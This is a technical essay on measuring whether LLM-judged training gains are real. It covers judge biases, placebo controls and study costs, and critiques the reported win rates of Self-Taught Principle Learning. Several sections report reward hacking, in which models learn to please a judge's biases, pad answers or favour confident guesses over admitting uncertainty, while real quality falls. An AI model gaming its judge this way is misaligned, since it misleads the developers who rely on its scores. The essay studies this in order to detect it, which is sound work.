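### A study that isolates the gain

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the new version of the Crewe assistant is really better. Single scores seem the safer main measure, because the rating model can remove severity and difficulty, while the tastes that pairwise comparison strengthens are harder to remove. A pairwise comparison on some of the prompts can serve as a check. The study has seven steps:

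1. Before any grading, pool the principles that either version chose, merge duplicates and add some that neither chose. A list of 20 might have 12 from the two versions, five that people wrote and three that are irrelevant to what the training was meant to change.
2. Have both versions answer the same 500 new prompts, and grade every response on all 20 principles.
3. Hide from the judge which version wrote the response and which principles it chose. This prevents bias from labels, though not from a familiar style.
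4. Use four judges from different model families, none of which took part in the training. People should score an anchor set with responses from both versions, large enough to detect the smallest gain of interest, since every judge may share the same mistaken preference.
5. Ask about one criterion per call and put the calls in random order, mixing old and new responses. If a company changes its model halfway through, the change then affects both versions about equally.
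6. Rescore the anchors on each date when grading takes place.
7. Include placebos, which are comparisons where the true gain is zero.

The order of the possible scores in the prompt should vary as well. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the five scores on a scale so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge without a position preference would pick each position about 20 per cent of the time. When Gemma 3 27B scored summaries, it picked the last position 31 per cent of the time and the first 12 per cent. The direction of the preference differed between judges. The order of criteria within a prompt also affected scores, which is another reason to score each criterion in a separate call.

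### Placebos and a positive control

For the simplest placebo, the developer submits some old responses twice and records one copy of each as "new". If the estimated gain clearly differs from zero, something is wrong with the judge or the procedure. In a pairwise check, the judge should declare a tie between a response and its exact copy.

This test is easy to pass. Usami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-empty texts. But it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Unchanged responses therefore can't replace placebos that differ in wording.

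Rewrites like those in the polishing test for halo fill this gap, if they change the originals only to match the new version's length or style and people check that the content is the same. If the rewrites score 0.3 logits above the originals and the new version scores 0.5 logits above the originals, style could explain 0.3 logits of that 0.5-logit gain.

One way to test for halo is to grade responses on a principle unrelated to the assistant's training, such as "be humorous" if the training had nothing to do with humour. The pass rate on that principle needs to be well away from 0 and 100 per cent, or the score will hardly move even if the halo is strong.

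A judge that gives every response the same score passes all of these tests, so the study also needs a positive control. This can be a set of deliberately damaged responses, such as those with the false claim about today's platforms, whose scores should fall. Usami and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 32B, under strict instructions, never preferred one of two identical answers but picked the better of two different answers in only 120 of 204 comparisons. Under neutral instructions, it also passed the test with identical answers, and it picked the better answer 168 times. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) offer a free tool in *Judge Reliability Harness* for generating and running stress tests on any combination of judge and criteria.

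### What the study costs

The main grading takes 500 prompts × 2 versions × 20 principles × 4 judges = 80,000 calls. At the price per call in Sunkavalli's essay audit, this would cost about $330, not counting the anchors and placebos. Pairwise grading in both orders would take the same number of calls, because each pair of responses would need two comparisons instead of two separate grades.

A linked partial design needs about a third as many calls. All four judges grade the responses to 50 prompts on every principle, which takes 8,000 calls. For the other 450 prompts, only one judge grades each principle, and the judges rotate across prompts and principles, which takes another 18,000. The total is 26,000 calls, or about $110. The same judge must grade both the old and the new response to a prompt on a given principle, so that its severity still cancels. The 50 fully graded prompts provide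 the data to compare the judges and link their scores.

The partial design loses little precision. Suppose the true gain on one principle varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and each judge's measurement of it adds random error of the same size. The standard error of the average gain is then 0.050 with the full design and 0.062 with the partial one. Keeping the full design but cutting the number of prompts to about 160 would save the same amount, but the standard error would be 0.088.

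### Which results support which conclusion

The table shows five invented patterns of results, in logits. "Other principles" are relevant ones that the new version did not choose.

| Gain on chosen principles | Gain on other principles | Gain from a style-only rewrite | Gain on chosen principles, human scores | Best-supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | The new version is better in general |
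| 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | It is better on its chosen principles only |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | It has traded some qualities for others, or picked the principles that suit it |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | The judges are rewarding polish |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The judges are rewarding something that people don't regard as better |

Real results will be less tidy, so each gain needs a margin of error. Verdicts on the same prompt are not independent, so the analyst should follow Liu and colleagues and treat each prompt, with all its verdicts, as one unit when calculating the margin.

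Comparing judges can help explain a gain. If scores rise only with the judge from the assistant's own model family, self-preference is the likely cause. With more than two versions of the assistant, the developer can also compare how each judge's scores change across them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount. It can't explain why an independent judge's scores fall while those of the judge used in training rise, although a bias that changes with the assistant's style could.

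Even the first pattern in the table shows only that the new version is better, not that working on its own principles made it better. Extra training of any kind might have had the same effect. To test this, the developer needs a third version with the same amount of training on the same prompts, but with principles that someone else chose. Grading it in full would take another 40,000 calls.

If the study finds no gain on any principle, the new version is probably no better, provided the judges reliably detected the damaged responses in the positive control and the margins of error are small. If the judges missed the damage, they could have missed an improvement too.

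## Gains that come from learning to satisfy the judge

In the proposed study of the Crewe assistant, the judges took no part in training. If one of them had supplied the training scores, its later verdicts would be much weaker evidence of improvement. Training moves a model towards whatever its judge rewards, whether that is quality or something else. The judge's scoring of this one model can therefore become more lenient with every round, even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

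### Leniency that grows with each version

This effect needs its own interaction term in the rating model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality(version) − difficulty − severity + leniency(judge, version)

The last part is the judge-by-version term. It is how much more generous a judge is to one version than its general severity would predict. Severity and difficulty still cancel in a before-and-after comparison, but this term doesn't, because each version has its own value:

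apparent gain = true gain + growth in leniency(judge, version)

Suppose a developer trains an assistant for three rounds on one judge's scores. An independent judge, 0.5 logits more severe, also grades each version, but the developer does not train on its scores.

| Round | Quality, logits | Training judge's extra leniency | Training judge's pass rate | Independent judge's pass rate | Gap between judges, logits |
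|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 38% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 60% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 71% | 50% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 79% | 48% | 1.4 |

The assistant gains 1.3 logits according to the training judge's verdicts, but only 0.4 of that is an improvement in quality. In the last round, its pass rate rises by 8 points even though it gets slightly worse. The initial gap of 0.5 logits is the ordinary difference in severity. The gap then widens by 0.9 logits, which is the judge-by-version term.

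Any split of the 1.3 logits between quality and leniency would fit the training judge's scores equally well. Adding a second judge would show only how much the two judges differ in leniency. Rescoring old responses as anchors doesn't help either, because the judge hasn't changed. The developer therefore needs human scores for the new version's responses.

The term can grow even if the judge's preferences stay fixed. If a judge adds 1 logit to any response containing a certain phrase, and the share of the model's responses containing it rises from 10 to 60 per cent, the judge's average leniency towards the model rises from 0.1 to 0.6 logits.

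Training finds such preferences by selection. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored above the group's average. Severity lowers every score in the group equally, so it doesn't affect what the model learns, but a preference for some responses over others does. Suppose that quality and fit with the judge's preference vary independently among eight responses, each with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The top-scoring response will be about 2.0 logits above the average, half from quality and half from preference. If the responses later differ less in quality (a standard deviation of 0.5) but as much in fit with the preference, the top one will be 1.6 logits above average, and only 0.3 of that will come from quality. If the preference conflicts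 with quality, as a preference for long answers conflicts with concision, quality can fall.

Random errors also push some responses to the top, but a model can't learn to repeat them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring during training. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors a model could learn to trigger could make progress stall or collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at the start.

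### Essays revised for a judge

Scores can also drift away from quality without further training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this with two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Reward hacking means raising the score that stands in for a goal without getting closer to the goal.

The experiment started from 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played both author and judge. As judge, it scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. It also gave an overall score and suggested improvements. As author, it rewrote the essay in response, and the cycle ran five times. Human graders with a background in the humanities scored every version by the same rubric, with three graders per essay. No grader saw two versions of the same essay, so none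 could tell that a text was a revision.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores dropped in the final round. Both kept rising only on conventions. In one sample, the model reworded a student's story about leading a choral speaking team but added no events, and the judge's score for details rose from 5 to 8.

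Pan and colleagues let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged clearly from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and the human scores for its later versions were rising.

Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share the same blind spots because they are the same model. But in their own results, another judge built on that model, which was given a single essay with no history, stayed close to the human scores even though it should have had the same blind spots. The leniency more likely came from the conversation, which included the judge's earlier advice and the author's attempt to follow it. If so, a developer can avoid most of the problem by scoring each version in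 a fresh prompt. That wouldn't work for a model whose training has changed what it writes.

### A training judge checked by a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied that case at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own fixed list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a training judge said the response met. For each subject, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the responses on the same criteria, but its grades did not affect training.

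Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They counted a new pass as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
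| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the whole panel rejected most of the work for which the model was newly getting credit by the end of training. Training models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave much the same medical result.

Part of the rise may be due to chance. The model writes new responses for each check, so some criteria go from fail to pass by luck. Once real progress stops, these lucky passes make up more of the new credits, so the share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the judge becomes no more lenient. But the model trained with the weak judge also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25 per cent of the gain, but their table of scores gives 19 per cent.) With the strong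 judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near there.

Even training with the weak judge produced a model that did better on HealthBench than the untrained one. The panel's average medical score for that run also rose, from 0.25 to 0.38, before ending at 0.36. The training judge's scores overstated this gain and did not show the later drop.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. Panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, and the strong training judge scored 80. The panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the credits that the strong judge gave, and some of those rejections may therefore be mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower, though it did much worse as a training judge. *Examining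 Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a judge's agreement score before training was a poor guide to how reliable it was during training. It also found that judges which reason before scoring were more reliable, and that a stronger judge's approval could still mislead.

The two training judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They passed responses that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or covered the right topic too loosely. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the wrong credits.

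### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't help when the criteria themselves are incomplete. A model may then satisfy more of the list and get worse in ways the list doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers, first with the rubric and then without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground:

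| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or other faults. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Responses became almost three times as long.

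Quality on the listed criteria has really gone up, and the judge may be right about every one of them. The problem is which criteria the average covers, so it is not a judge-by-version term in the rating model. More judges using the same rubric wouldn't reveal it, but a few extra criteria might.

The size of the reversal may be overstated, because the instructions given to the judges without the rubric favoured the untrained model. They were to pay special attention to false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. No people made the same comparison. On HealthBench, where 22.5 per cent of the weight is for avoiding faults, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in only about 57 per cent of the comparisons that produced a winner, and its lead in overall rating was 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain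 the model on a more balanced rubric, so the imbalance is a plausible but unproven cause of the decline.

### Biases planted on purpose

In the training runs at Scale AI, nobody knew exactly which biases the judges had. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by building judges with a known fault. They describe any judge's score as a sum:

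score = true quality + bias + random error

They define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias while true quality stays flat or falls. To create a known bias, they added a fixed bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had a chosen superficial feature. The bonus never changed, so the average bias could grow only if the model produced the feature more often. That growth is the judge-by-version term in isolation, measured in points instead of logits.

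They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings, using four features and two sets of tasks. In six settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The two scores began to diverge between step 68 and step 478, depending on the setting. This tended to happen sooner when the feature already correlated with good answers, probably because training reinforced both together.

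In the other two settings the model never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in those tasks for the model to come across it, and that longer training might have changed the result. A biased judge is therefore not enough by itself, because the model also has to produce the rewarded feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

The damage on outside tests was uneven. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The three models that exploited a bias in the health tasks scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1, so two of them still beat the untrained model. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, all three affected models fell below the untrained score of 31.7, to between 23.7 and 27.3. Several affected models lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares the answers. A second judge may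 favor the same features that the first one rewarded in training. The experiment has the same limitation, because it used the ordinary judge's score as a proxy for true quality, and that judge was also a language model.

### Two judges during one training run

A developer can watch for these biases in ordinary training, where nobody plants them, by having a second judge grade the model along the way. Yang and colleagues did this in their *Rubric Dropout* experiments, using a stronger judge every 20 steps on questions outside the training set. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall. The training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

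Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't explain such a split. Their argument holds if the bias shifts every score by the same number of points, but not always if the bias is fixed in logits. Suppose training improves one criterion by 1 logit and worsens another by 1 logit, and a strict judge is always 2 logits more severe than a lenient one.

| Judge | Criterion that improves | Criterion that worsens | Average |
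|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% → 73% | 88% → 73% | 69% → 73% |
| Strict | 12% → 27% | 50% → 27% | 31% → 27% |

The averages move apart although neither judge's severity has changed. Fitting the rating model to each criterion would distinguish this case from growing leniency. A fall of 22 points would need a large trade-off between criteria, so growing leniency is probably the main cause in the science run. In either case, the fall in the strict judge's average is a useful warning that something has got worse.

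As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that no single criterion is always rewarded. With about half of the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science questions. The decline became smaller but didn't stop. Peak scores were about the same with and without the remedy, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have had a better model than either full run produced.

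Finding the peak normally takes a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need one. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities draw closer as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. In the runs with the weak judge, they stopped converging partway through, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest when training ended.

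### From fixed rubrics to self-chosen principles

In all of these training experiments, the model could change only its answers, because someone else had written the criteria. A model that chooses its own principles can also raise its score by changing the criteria. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and then an answer, and a separate judge checks the answer against the list.

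Yu and colleagues anticipated that the model might write a few trivial criteria and meet them all, so they added a reward for lists of about ten criteria. Without this reward, the average list on a set of open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 criteria to 4.5. The share of experts' criteria that the answers met fell from 50.1 to 45.6 per cent. Self-written criteria can also become uninformative without getting easier. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion no longer separates good responses from bad ones once every response satisfies it.

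The same experiments give good evidence that learning to meet self-written criteria can produce real improvement. In one run, the reward measured answer quality only by how well the answer met the model's own list of criteria.

| Test | Own criteria met, before → after | Prompts with every instruction followed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 58.9% → 69.0% | 61.0% → 64.7% |
| IFBench | 60.2% → 75.5% | 19.1% → 25.9% |

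The last column doesn't depend on the model's criteria. The two columns measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure inflation, but a reader couldn't have worked out the second from the first. After this stage of training, the lists were also less useful for grading anyone else's answers. A judge using them to choose between answers was right 68.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent with the earlier lists. Yu and colleagues conclude that the lists had turned into cues for the model's own writing. That may be fine for the writing, but it is a reason not to grade a later version of the model by its own list.

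It is not known whether self-chosen principles make the judge-by-version term larger or smaller than fixed rubrics do. The term could be larger because a principle such as "be direct" applies to nearly every prompt, so a habit that raises the judge's score for it raises scores almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues make this point about generic criteria. When a model writes the list, there may also be nobody to notice what it omits. On the other hand, "be concise" penalises the padding that the medical rubrics encouraged, so the finding about length probably doesn't apply to a list that includes it. A list that changes from prompt to prompt may also be harder to exploit, for the same reason that leaving out random criteria helped.

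It matters more whether the judge that measures the gain also helped produce it. If the judge supplied the training scores or picked the revisions that the model learned from, selection directly favored its preferences, and the results from fixed rubrics should apply at least in direction. If the developer selected revisions in some other way, such as by their closeness to a reference answer, the judge's preferences don't directly affect what the model learns. But reference answers have their own style, and if the judge happens to favor it, the judge will become more lenient as the model learns to write that way.

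## The gains reported for Self-Taught Principle Learning

Ramji and colleagues, at IBM Research, report that three small models improved over four rounds of training. In the last round, the new versions won 68.9, 67.6 and 73.4 per cent of comparisons with the original models, judged on principles the new versions had generated. The judge that measured these gains took no part in training, because the researchers selected the revisions the models learned from by closeness to a reference answer. Comparing the new versions with the originals removes some of the distortions described so far but leaves others.

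### From first answer to trained model

The method needs prompts that already have a good answer. Ramji and colleagues collected 100,000 in equal parts from four public datasets, which cover conversations about helpfulness and harm, general instructions, summaries of Reddit posts and questions about Wikipedia articles. The first round used 50,000 prompts and each later round 10,000 new ones. Each round has six steps:

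1. The model answers the prompt.
2. A program measures how far the answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the overlap is above 0.4, the answer needs no revision.
3. Otherwise, the model sees its own answer beside the reference answer and names a principle that would make the two more alike. It does this 16 times.
4. For each principle, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, without seeing the reference answer.
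5. The program picks the rewrite with the most overlap. If even that one is no closer to the reference than the first answer was, the program discards the prompt.
6. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) teaches the model to follow its first answer with the principle and the best rewrite.

The next round starts from the trained model. When used, the model writes a draft, names a principle and rewrites the draft in one reply, without a reference answer.

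The paper derives these steps from expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model with a hidden variable. Here the hidden variable is the principle, and training tries to raise this probability:

P(reference | prompt, draft) = Σ P(reference | prompt, draft, principle, rewrite) × P(principle, rewrite | prompt, draft)

The sum runs over all possible principles and rewrites. The first factor is proportional to the increase in overlap, or zero if there is no increase. The first five steps look for principles and rewrites that contribute a lot to the sum, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce them. The algorithm is cruder than the derivation because it keeps only the best rewrite for each prompt instead of weighting rewrites by their improvement.

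The overlap measure, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference answer for the Crewe traveller is "Probably yes, if your trains use neighbouring platforms." The rewrite "You probably will, if your trains use neighbouring platforms" scores 0.82. "Yes, as long as both platforms are close together" scores 0.24, although it gives much the same advice. The method could therefore teach a model to imitate the wording of the reference answers without giving better answers. This seems to have mattered little, because the round-three win rates changed by less than one point when Ramji and colleagues had another language model, Phi-4, score closeness instead.

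In the optional clustering step, a program groups principles with similar meanings and replaces each group with its most central member. Ramji and colleagues chose the grouping threshold by hand and made sure at least 30 groups remained in each of the first three rounds. An automatic search for the threshold gave very similar results. In round four, Llama's list had 29 principles and Qwen's had 49. Of Qwen's 49, 22 contain the word "clarity" or "clarify".

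### The judge's question

The judge was Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically for evaluation. For each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, it compared the new version's rewrite with the original model's response and picked the one that better reflected the principle the new version had named, such as "Directness".

The paper borrows IFEval's prompts but not its automatic checks, so its "IFEval win rate" is not a score for following the instructions.

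In one of the paper's examples, Llama is prompted to write a blog post about Japan in under 300 words, and its draft is about 320 words long. The model names the principle "Conciseness and Clarity" and produces a rewrite well under the limit, an improvement that IFEval's program would have detected. But the rewrite also places the temple Kinkaku-ji in Tokyo, when the draft had correctly placed it in Kyoto. A judge that considers only concision and clarity has little reason to penalise this mistake.

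In another example, a cover letter has to end with a particular sentence. The draft and the rewrite end the same way, and the rewrite is just a little more assertive. Prometheus could score the rewrite as a win for "Directness and Assertiveness", while a program that checked the ending would find no difference.

### Four rounds, three models

Ramji and colleagues compared their method with a version of STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, an earlier method) that also learns to write a draft and a rewrite, but without a principle in between. The table shows how often each version beat the original model.

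| Model | Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | With principles | 65.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | STaR | 55.5% | 57.7% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | With principles | 65.1% | 65.2% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | STaR | 57.3% | 59.5% | 61.9% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | With principles | 68.2% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
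| Qwen 2.5 7B | STaR | 61.0% | 63.0% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

With 541 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. The figures are averages over five runs, which reduces the error from random variation between runs but not the error from the choice of prompts. All three models clearly beat 50 per cent. The evidence for continued improvement is much weaker, because the models trained with principles gained only 3.3, 2.5 and 5.2 points between round one and round four.

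The paper also reports results on two general benchmarks, which do not use the models' principles. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, and the win rate is adjusted for length. In MT-Bench, GPT-4o scores responses in 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Model | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, STaR | AlpacaEval, with principles | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, STaR | MT-Bench, with principles |
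|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 26.9% | 31.8% | 33.4% | 7.46 | 7.56 | 7.71 |
| Granite | 30.2% | 35.6% | 38.4% | 7.83 | 7.96 | 8.04 |
| Qwen | 30.4% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 6.83 | 7.14 | 7.24 |

These are round-four scores. Llama and Granite had done better on AlpacaEval in round three, at 35.6 and 39.8 per cent.

### Distortions in the principle win rates

Prometheus's general severity cancels out, as in any pairwise comparison. Simple self-preference is unlikely, because Prometheus 2 is based on a Mistral model and the graded models come from Meta, IBM and Alibaba.

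The effect of choosing the principle doesn't cancel out. The new version names its principle after writing a draft, so it will tend to name something the draft lacks. Ramji and colleagues suggest that these drafts resemble the original model's responses. If so, the principle often describes a weakness in the original model's response, and the new version has just rewritten its own answer to fix that weakness. In the earlier best-of-five example, choosing a favourable principle alone produced a win rate of 64 per cent.

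The STaR baseline had no such advantage, because Prometheus graded it on whatever principle the other model had named for the same prompt. Its deficit of 5 to 7 points in round four may therefore partly reflect the use of the other model's principles. But STaR achieved 63 to 76 per cent of the other method's gain, measured in logits, without naming any principles, which limits how much of that gain the choice of principles can explain. The principles were not entirely neutral for STaR, though, since it had learned from rewrites that followed principles of the same kind.

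Another baseline suggests that 50 per cent is too low a starting point. Models fine-tuned only on reference answers won 55.8 to 56.9 per cent of the principle comparisons, although their AlpacaEval scores were slightly lower than the original models'. Many of the reference answers are short summaries or factual answers, so learning from them may have made the models more concise and direct. That would help on some of the most common principles without making the answers better overall. If a win rate of about 56 per cent is possible without general improvement, adjusting for it reduces the round-four results to roughly 63, 62 and 68 per cent.

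The paper uses only one judge, so it can't measure that judge's biases. Its appendices repeat the Prometheus comparison on the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench prompts, but they contain no human ratings and no second judge of how well responses follow the principles. Phi-4 only selected training examples. Prometheus may be lenient on directness in particular, or it may favour polished text or the style of the reference answers, and any of these biases could contribute to the win rates. The paper doesn't report whether Prometheus judged each pair in both orders.

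The halving of the lists over the four rounds looks less serious. In round four, the models trained with the shortened lists won 69.1, 68.4 and 72.1 per cent, within 1.3 points of the models trained without them. But the paper gives no win rates for individual principles, so readers can't tell whether the models moved towards principles that were easier to win on.

Even when a judge correctly finds that a response follows a principle, the response may not be a better answer. Llama's list includes "Provide a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" for cases where direct information is not available. An assistant that follows this principle more closely may get worse at admitting uncertainty. The principle probably helped during training because a guess can share words with a short reference answer, while an admission of ignorance rarely does.

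### Do the rounds add up?

The paper also reports how often each round's model beat the previous round's, which allows a consistency check that Ramji and colleagues did not carry out. If all the comparisons measured quality on one scale, the gains from successive rounds, in logits, would add up to the total gain over the original model. Llama's four gains of 0.65, 0.33, 0.17 and −0.02 add up to about 1.1 logits, which corresponds to a win rate of 75.5 per cent against the original. The reported win rate is 68.9 per cent, or 0.8 logits.

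| Model | Round 1 against original | Round 2 against round 1 | Round 3 against round 2 | Round 4 against round 3 | Round 4 against original, chained | Round 4 against original, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 65.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 49.4% | 75.5% | 68.9% |
| Granite | 65.1% | 62.3% | 58.0% | 47.9% | 79.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen | 68.2% | 61.2% | 63.4% | 60.8% | 90.1% | 73.4% |

Llama's discrepancy could be due to chance. Granite's is about three standard errors and Qwen's almost six, if the comparisons are independent. The conflict is visible in Qwen's second round even without conversion to logits. The second-round model beat its predecessor in 61.2 per cent of comparisons, but its win rate against the original model was 2 points lower than its predecessor's.

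Averaging over unlike prompts can also produce this mismatch, so it doesn't prove that the judge was biased. Suppose training helps with the same half of the prompts in every round and makes no difference to the rest. To reach its overall win rate of 68.2 per cent in round one, Qwen would have to win 86.4 per cent of comparisons on the prompts where it improved and 50 per cent on the others. By round four, it would win 99 per cent on the first half and still 50 per cent on the second, for an average of 75 per cent, close to the reported 73.4. The same assumption gives 71 per cent for Llama and 73 per cent for Granite. Real prompts wouldn't divide so neatly, but differences between them could explain much of the mismatch.

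The changing principles are another possible cause. In each comparison, Prometheus presumably used the principle that the newer model had named. The newer model would then benefit from choosing the principle four times in the chain, but only once in the direct comparison between round four and the original. If that benefit is the same each time and nothing else causes the discrepancies, it is worth 0.11 logits for Llama, 0.21 for Granite and 0.40 for Qwen. Without it, their win rates against the original models would be about 66, 63 and 65 per cent, so the gains would be smaller but would not disappear.

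The comparisons may also have pitted different kinds of responses against each other. In the caption to the round-on-round results, the opponent is the previous round's model, but the text refers to initial responses from the trained model's own revisions. If Prometheus compared new rewrites with old drafts instead of old rewrites, each round's opponent was weaker than it should have been, and the chained figures are too high.

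A comparison within each model gives some support to the idea that the choice of principle matters. In round four, Prometheus chose each trained model's rewrite over the same model's draft 73.4, 77.8 and 82.1 per cent of the time, more often than it chose the rewrite over the original model's response. If all the responses were placed on a single scale, the trained models' drafts would therefore lose 55, 63 and 62 per cent of comparisons with the original models' responses.

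Training may have made the drafts worse, since it rewards only the principle and the rewrite. Bell and colleagues guarded against this in their follow-up study by penalising the model whenever a judge preferred the untrained model's response to its draft. But the pattern would also appear if the drafts were no worse than before, because the model names a principle that its own draft fails to follow, and the original model's response to the same prompt may not share that weakness.

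### Evidence that the models improved

The strongest evidence for a real gain comes from the general benchmarks. AlpacaEval scores rose by 6.5, 8.2 and 9.8 points, well beyond sampling error, and they are adjusted for length, so longer responses don't explain the rise. Both versions of each model face the same opponent, so the difference in logits between their scores implies that the new versions would win about 58, 59 and 61 per cent of direct comparisons with the old ones. These figures are 9 to 13 points below the win rates on self-chosen principles. The difference could come from a favourable choice of principles or from the change of judge and prompts.

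In the paper's AlpacaEval results, the general win rate and Prometheus's scores on the chosen principles also moved together. Each of the three models had three round-to-round changes, and in all nine both measures rose or both fell. For Llama in round four, for example, the general win rate fell from 35.6 to 33.4 per cent and the principle score from 68.7 to 64.6. Prometheus's verdicts therefore seem to track something that another judge also scores highly, which could be quality or a style that both judges favour.

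Round one provides the best evidence that the principles themselves helped. Both methods trained each model on the same number of examples, and the main difference was whether the examples included a principle. Llama reached 32.2 per cent on AlpacaEval with principles and 29.1 per cent without. The other two models showed similar differences. On MT-Bench, STaR's first round left all three models within 0.03 points of where they started, while training with principles raised their scores by 0.16 to 0.20. But the paper doesn't test whether principles from a person or another model would have worked as well as those the models chose themselves.

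Ramji and colleagues also report that Llama and Granite had stopped improving by round four, when their win rates against round three were below 50 per cent. They suggest using these round-on-round comparisons to decide when to stop training. This is useful advice even if the exact percentages are unreliable, though a fall below 50 per cent would be easier to trust if the judge used principles that neither version had picked.

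### Data that would decide the matter

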